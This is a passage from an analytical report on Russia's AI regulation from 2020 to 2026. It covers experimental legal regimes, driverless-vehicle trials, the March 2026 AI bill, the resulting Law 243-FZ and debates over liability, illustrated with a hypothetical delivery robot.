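- **Cars:** Russia had no procedure for admitting vehicles at the two highest levels of automation to public roads. The drafters wanted tests with a remote operator instead of a driver, fewer certification tests, and rules on commercial use and liability.
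- **Railways and ships:** They asked for rules on shunting locomotives without drivers and on ships without crews.
- **Factories:** No rules directly covered autonomous vehicles, even on a company's own closed site.
- **Medicine:** Medical robots had no registration procedure suited to them, and it was unclear who was liable when AI contributed to a patient's injury.

This is close to the German practice that Elena Seredkina pointed to in the 2019 discussion of the convention. The drawback is that a machine can be left out if it fits no industry's rules, which may be true of a pavement delivery robot.

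### How much of the Concept Russia carried out

Neznamov and colleagues estimate that Russia had carried out more than half of the Concept's provisions by late 2024, but they don't list those provisions or explain how they counted them. Neznamov had helped to write the plan he was assessing. All three authors worked for Sberbank, which had a stake in the policy as a large user of AI.

Their first example, the federal law on experimental legal regimes, is also doubtful. The law dates from 31 July 2020, nineteen days before the cabinet approved the Concept. The Concept called for such regimes, but it cannot have caused a law that already existed.

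A better example is a law of August 2024 that lets the digital ministry require organisations to anonymise personal data and upload it to a state system, where developers can work with it. The Concept had called for freer use of anonymised data. It had also called for driverless vehicles to move from experiments to permanent use, but in mid-2025 the government was still preparing a law on them and companies were running them under experimental regimes.

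The Concept expired on 31 December 2024. The digital ministry and the AI Alliance, an association of large companies, prepared a successor to run until 2030. In August 2025, www1.ru (2025) reported that experts were discussing the draft, which would then go to other ministries for approval. As of early December 2026, there is no known report that the government has approved it.

The draft contained principles but no specific bills. PLUSworld's *Draft development concept 2030 prepared to regulate relations in AI technologies* (2025) lists a human-centred approach, trust, technological sovereignty, respect for people's autonomy and free will, a ban on harming people, and the prevention of "anthropomorphization". The last principle could be taken as a rejection of robot personality, but it might equally be aimed at chatbots that pretend to be human.

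### What became of the draft's circle

By the end of 2019, Neznamov had moved from Dentons to Sberbank, where he was an executive director in a centre that processed data for government agencies. ICT.Moscow's *Andrey Neznamov has been appointed chairman of the international group* (2020) names him as a co-author of both the National Strategy and the Concept. He was appointed to chair a Council of Europe group that consulted governments, researchers and businesses on AI regulation.

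He later became chairman of the commission that implements Russia's 2021 AI Code of Ethics. The AI Alliance wrote this voluntary code with support from the Ministry of Economic Development and the government's Analytical Center. Vladislav Arkhipov, who co-wrote the Grishin draft and now heads the department of legal theory and history at St Petersburg State University, also sits on the commission, according to the AI Ethics Advisory Council's *Members of Advisory Council*.

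Naumov went on to research questions that the draft had raised. He was a lead author on a report from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, *Legal Aspects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Naumov, Chekhovskaya, Braginets and colleagues, 2021), which covers liability, legally significant decisions and contracts made with AI. The report treats an autonomous AI system as a "technical agent" through which people deal with each other. In its view, the legally relevant will is that of the person, who forms it when they start using the system and accepts the legal consequences in advance.

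On this view, whoever set the delivery robot to work would be bound by its order for batteries, and the robot would need no legal personality. This answers Uvarkin's objection that a robot-agent has no human will behind it, but it also removes the limit on the owner's liability that made the robot-agent attractive to businesses. Naumov and his co-authors also wrote that Russia's scientific and expert community had too little influence on the decisions of state institutions.

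### What the drafters said about Grishin's proposal

No drafter or official is known to have credited the Grishin draft with shaping the Strategy or the Concept, or to have explained why the state did not take it up. The Concept lists the Strategy, the Digital Economy programme and a 2017 strategy for the information society among the documents taken into account, but not the draft. Neznamov's 2019 article does not mention the draft either, although it cites books that Arkhipov and Naumov wrote or edited. In the article, he complained that Russian legal scholars had hardly studied AI regulation.

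He did mention the draft in 2025, when he and his co-authors listed it first among several attempts at a general AI law, followed by the Model Convention and the 2018 Dentons study. They described it as a framework for robotics law that was meant to encourage public discussion. Arkhipov and Naumov gave the same purpose at the time, but calling the draft a framework is inaccurate, since it only amended the Civil Code.

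The list shows that an author of state policy remembered the draft as the start of a debate, but is weaker evidence that the draft influenced that policy. All three items came from Dentons or its lawyers, and Neznamov had worked on the convention himself, so he was likely to remember them. He and his co-authors do not link any of the three to the wording of the Strategy or the Concept.

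## Experimental legal regimes and the 2026 bill: supervised trials and human liability

Russia allowed limited trials of AI before the cabinet approved the 2020 Concept, its plan for regulating the technology. The president signed a law for Moscow on 24 April 2020 and a nationwide law on 31 July. Both laws created experimental legal regimes, or regulatory sandboxes, which temporarily exempt participants from some ordinary rules. In March 2026 the government published a general AI bill that divided liability among developers, operators and users, but it dropped that part before parliament passed the law in July.

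### How an experimental regime works

Road rules written for human drivers may keep a driverless lorry off public roads. Its maker then can't test it in traffic, and officials get no evidence on which to change the rules. The nationwide law, Law 258-FZ, offers a way out:

1. A company or public body proposes a trial to the Ministry of Economic Development and identifies the rules that stand in its way.
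2. The ministry consults the agencies responsible for the field and representatives of business.
3. The government approves a programme by resolution, or the central bank does so for financial services. The programme fixes the place, the duration, the conditions for taking part and the rules it lifts.
4. The participants run the trial while officials monitor it.
5. When the term ends, the exemptions lapse unless the authorities extend them. Officials assess whether to make them part of ordinary law.

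Gowling WLG's *A new experimental legal framework in Russia shows the perils and promise* (2020) gives the maximum term as three years, with a possible extension. The law initially covered medicine, transport, construction, finance, distance selling, municipal services, industry and agriculture.

The government cannot override a federal law by resolution, so parliament first had to amend the laws for each field to permit exemptions. It did this in a companion act, Law 331-FZ of 2 July 2021. According to Neznamov and colleagues, the act opened the way for trials of driverless taxis, heavy cargo drones, telemedicine and the analysis of health and economic data.

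The best argument for these regimes is that officials can see how a machine behaves before they write permanent rules for it. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, favour developing AI law gradually for this reason and warn against imposing rigid barriers too early. Trials also produce the accident statistics that insurers lacked in 2020. But participants get a head start over competitors who must still obey the ordinary rules, and people who share the road with test vehicles have not agreed to take part.

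### Moscow's experiment and personal data

Law 123-FZ set up a single regime for Moscow, planned to run from 1 July 2020 to 1 July 2025. It defined AI almost exactly as the National Strategy had, including the comparison with human results. Neznamov had said the definition was only for the Strategy, but within months it was in a federal law, though one that applied only to Moscow.

The main dispute was over anonymised data. Law 123-FZ amended the federal law on personal data so that organisations could process such data, including health information, to make state and municipal administration more effective. This could help a hospital system that needs many patient records to look for early signs of a disease. Asking every patient for consent would be slow and might leave out the sickest.

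But removing names does not always make people anonymous. A record of daily journeys shows where someone sleeps and works, which may be enough to identify them. The law barred participants from storing the personal data outside Moscow or giving it to anyone outside the experiment. Gowling WLG found this hard to reconcile with the common use of cloud storage. The restriction did not address misuse by the city government and registered participating companies, which were allowed to have the data. The law also did not settle how they should erase the data or who would be liable if the anonymisation failed.

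Critics in parliament introduced a bill to postpone the law until July 2025, which would have given legislators time to address officials' responsibility for misusing data. Its explanatory note mentioned public concern about tracking and facial recognition. The experiment was also due to end in July 2025, so the postponement would have effectively cancelled it unless parliament moved the end date too. The bill drew criticism at its first reading.

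It is difficult to tell what the experiment achieved. Companies had been testing driverless cars in Moscow since 2019, so the regime did not start those tests. No known published evaluation shows which exemptions companies used or whether those exemptions harmed anyone's privacy. It is also unclear whether parliament extended the regime beyond July 2025.

### Sixteen regimes, mostly for vehicles

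In October 2020 the government listed the technologies that could qualify for an experimental regime under the nationwide law, in ten groups with about 50 subgroups. The list included robotics, so a delivery robot could in principle have had its own trial. By 2025 there were 16 regimes, and Buryaga and colleagues report that 13 of them concerned unmanned vehicles. Another area was collecting data on individual diagnoses and health for a "personal health assistant".

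According to Neznamov and colleagues, Russia is developing its rules for highly automated vehicles through three experimental legal regimes. One covers driverless freight on the M-11 Neva, the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. The government established it by Resolution 1849 of 17 October 2022, as part of an initiative to create unmanned logistics corridors.

A motorway is a sensible place to begin trials because it has no pedestrian crossings and the traffic on each side moves in one direction. For the same reasons, success there is weak evidence of how well a vehicle would drive in a city.

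Even on a motorway, a short trial cannot establish that driverless lorries are as safe as ordinary ones. If human drivers cause one death for every 50 million kilometres, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 150 million without a death before officials could be 95% confident that it was no more dangerous. A hundred lorries, each covering 200,000 kilometres a year, would need seven and a half years. Officials can learn more quickly from near misses and minor collisions, but only by assuming that these predict deaths.

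A three-year term starting in October 2022 would have ended in October 2025. In the summer of 2025 the government was still working on a permanent law for driverless vehicles, so the companies needed extensions or new regimes to keep their vehicles on the road.

### The delivery robot in a trial

In 2024 parliament amended Law 258-FZ to deal with accidents in AI trials. Participants must insure their liability for harm, and a commission investigates when harm occurs.

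Suppose the courier firm runs its delivery robot under such a regime and the robot knocks down a pedestrian. The firm is the participant in the regime, and the robot is its equipment. A programme might lift the requirement for a human operator, but that alone would not change the rules on compensation. If the robot is a source of increased danger, the firm must pay regardless of fault, and its insurer covers the cost up to the policy limit. The commission can examine whether the software, the maintenance or the firm's own handling caused the accident, which the pedestrian could hardly do alone.

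The Grishin draft would have protected the pedestrian less well. It required no insurance or investigation, and in some cases liability could have passed from the firm to the manufacturer, the repair firm or the robot itself.

The unpaid battery supplier is also better off in the supervised trial. The robot has no legal personality, so the battery order binds the business that used the robot, and that business owes the full 300,000 roubles.

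The pedestrian may still have to go to court if the insurer disputes the claim, since the commission investigates accidents but does not award compensation. The insurance requirement applies only to trials, so other legislation would have to require insurance once a machine moves into ordinary use.

### The March 2026 bill

A general law was meant to supply rules for ordinary use. Public discussion of one draft began in February 2025, and on 18 March 2026 the digital ministry published another, the bill on the foundations of state regulation of the uses of AI. BGP Litigation (2026), a Russian law firm, summarised it in *The AI Law in Russia*. The bill covered five kinds of actor:

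- the developer of an AI model;
- the operator of an AI system;
- the owner of an AI service;
- the user;
- public authorities.

The 2026 bill did not give AI legal personality. It made people and organisations liable for whatever stage of the process they could influence. Developers, operators and service owners would be liable for harm caused by defects they could have found with reasonable care, unless they had taken measures to prevent the harm. Users would be liable for unlawful use of an AI's output if they had obtained that output deliberately or had broken the conditions of use. An operator who had paid a victim could recover the money from the developer by proving that the defect was the developer's fault.

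This arrangement gives everyone in the chain a reason to be careful. A developer who knows that operators can reclaim their losses will test a model more thoroughly, and an operator cannot shift the blame for its own poor maintenance to the developer. BGP Litigation pointed out that courts would need a way to establish where in the chain the fault arose, and that Russia had no case law on such disputes.

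But the chain could leave a victim without compensation. Suppose the delivery robot fails to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, because of a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed. The developer would not be liable, because it could not have found the flaw, and neither would the operator, because the bill excused operators for hidden defects. This is very close to the accident that led Gadzhiev and Voinikanis to consider giving robots their own funds. Under Article 1079 of the Civil Code, however, the possessor of a dangerous robot would have to pay. The bill also promised compensation under civil law, so a court would have had to decide which rule prevailed.

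In this case even the Grishin draft protected the pedestrian better, because a manufacturer that took over the possessor's liability had to pay regardless of fault.

The bill was more generous to people affected by automated decisions, who could ask for an explanation and a human review and, in cases chosen by the government, insist on service without AI. But the existing personal data law is stricter in one respect, because it generally prohibits decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing unless the person consents in writing. The bill required only that people be told about such decisions and be able to challenge them.

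Some of the bill's provisions resemble those in Robopravo's Model Convention. The bill required operators to suspend a system immediately if it threatened life or health, and required service owners to tell people they were dealing with AI, unless it was obvious. The convention had called for a red button and for disclosure and consent. These ideas are common in AI regulation, however, and the bill left out the convention's most distinctive proposal, the presumption that AI is dangerous.

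### A register, but not of robots

The bill did provide for a register of "trusted" AI models. Only these could be used in state information systems and in important critical infrastructure belonging to state bodies and state corporations. To qualify, a model had to process data only in Russia and meet both the security requirements of two federal agencies, the FSB and FSTEC, and the quality standards set for its industry.

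The Grishin draft had also proposed a register of models, and in both cases registration made a privilege available. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have registered a robot model so that owners could turn individual robots into robot-agents. Registration under the 2026 bill gave software access to state systems but did not affect its legal status. Governments register many things, including medicines and aircraft, so the similarity is not evidence of borrowing.

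### Objections from bankers and civil lawyers

The public consultation on the bill closed on 15 April, according to dig.watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* (2026). In late May Elvira Nabiullina, the head of Russia's central bank, told a banking congress that overregulation was the main risk with AI. Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026) reports that she wanted the law to define the basic concepts and encourage Russian models. She thought detailed restrictions, based on risks that not everyone understood, would halt development.

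Andrei Kostin, head of the state bank VTB, said Russia lagged far behind the United States and China and needed the most liberal legislation possible. Vladimir Verkhoshinsky of Alfa Bank went further and said that regulating AI at this stage was unnecessary and impossible.

Nabiullina's point about timing has some merit. Rules written for one generation of models may not suit the next, and mistakes in a federal law are slow to correct. But the banks had an interest in the outcome, because they use AI to decide whom to lend to. A customer turned down by a faulty model gains little from faster development, and the right to have a person review the decision would not have stopped the bank from using the model.

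The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation found that parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Denuo attributes the later cuts to this criticism. The bankers' objections may also have contributed, since the cuts followed within weeks of the congress.

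By 22 June the government had rewritten the bill. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that the new version no longer required AI content to be labelled, and left responsibility for the results of neural networks to be settled in subordinate acts. The new version also dropped the trusted models.

### The law that parliament passed

The State Duma adopted the shorter bill on 8 July 2026, and the upper house approved it on 17 July. The president signed it as Law 243-FZ, and Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that it appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July. The March bill was due to take effect on 1 September 2027, but the new law's main provisions came into force on 1 September 2026. Others follow on 1 March 2027.

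The law has 13 articles and applies to large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build other software. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) give YandexGPT, GigaChat and ChatGPT as examples in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*. To qualify, a model must have at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and must perform intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above that of humans. The comparison with human results goes back to the National Strategy. The definition also describes the models as computer programs, which rules out treating them as persons.

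Most of the law is about supporting Russian developers. It creates two privileged categories:

- **Sovereign models:** a Russian-controlled company must develop the model at every stage and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training.
- **National models:** the developer must also be Russian, but may use foreign components with an open-source licence.

Sovereign and national models must process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government will decide how to check this. From March 2027 it may also reserve certain uses for these models, though some existing systems have until September 2032 to switch. Only developers of sovereign and national models must keep a model secure, set rules for its operation and document its limits, as Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law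 Concerning AI* (2026) explains.

In *New Laws in Russia* (2026), Kirill Chernovol of the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow economic research centre, points out that a bank's system for assessing borrowers and a factory's system for spotting defects are too small and specialised to fall under the law, although a wrong credit assessment can cost people money and a missed defect can put unsafe products on sale. The law probably wouldn't cover the software that steers a delivery robot either. If the robot ran on a large foundation model, the law would cover the model but still not establish who compensates an injured pedestrian.

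Anton Nemkin, a member of the Duma's committee on information policy, defended the omissions, telling Kulikov and Kapranov (2026) in *The State Duma Has Adopted a Law on Artificial Intelligence* that legislators had deliberately left out excessive rules and industry details so that regulation could develop with the technology. In the same article, Roman Mezentsev, an independent expert on banking technology, wanted the law to specify whether the user, the company that deployed the model or the developer pays when a model's invented answer causes damage. He also wanted bank customers to have the right to a human review of credit decisions, which the March bill would have given them.

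### Liability after the law

The removal of the liability rules probably helped the pedestrian. The new law contains no rule that could apply in place of Article 1079, so the possessor of a dangerous robot remains liable without fault. Someone who loses money because of a chatbot's bad advice is in a weaker position, because a chatbot is hardly a source of increased danger. That person has to rely on a contract, consumer law or the general rules on fault.

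Officials are still discussing how to divide responsibility. At a round table in the upper house on 29 September 2026, Oleg Kipkaev of the Prosecutor General's Office said that AI itself bears no responsibility. Dmitry Litvinov (2026) reported in the newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta that Kipkaev wanted responsibility clearly divided between the developer, the organisation that deploys a system and the person who uses the result. Kipkaev added that nobody should be formally responsible for a decision that they have no real power to change. An employee who must approve hundreds of an AI's recommendations an hour would be in that position.

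In October a group of experts published a draft law on the safe use of AI systems, which Bogdan Bobrov (2026) describes in *A Law for the Neural Network*. The draft would bring back a register of trusted systems and human review of important decisions, and set out how to divide liability for errors. Sergey Karpovich of the IT company T1 told Bobrov that the law should divide responsibility but leave technical requirements to lower-ranking rules, which are easier to update. The digital ministry was then preparing six government resolutions to fill in the details of Law 243-FZ. As of early December 2026, there is no known report that the government has endorsed the experts' draft.
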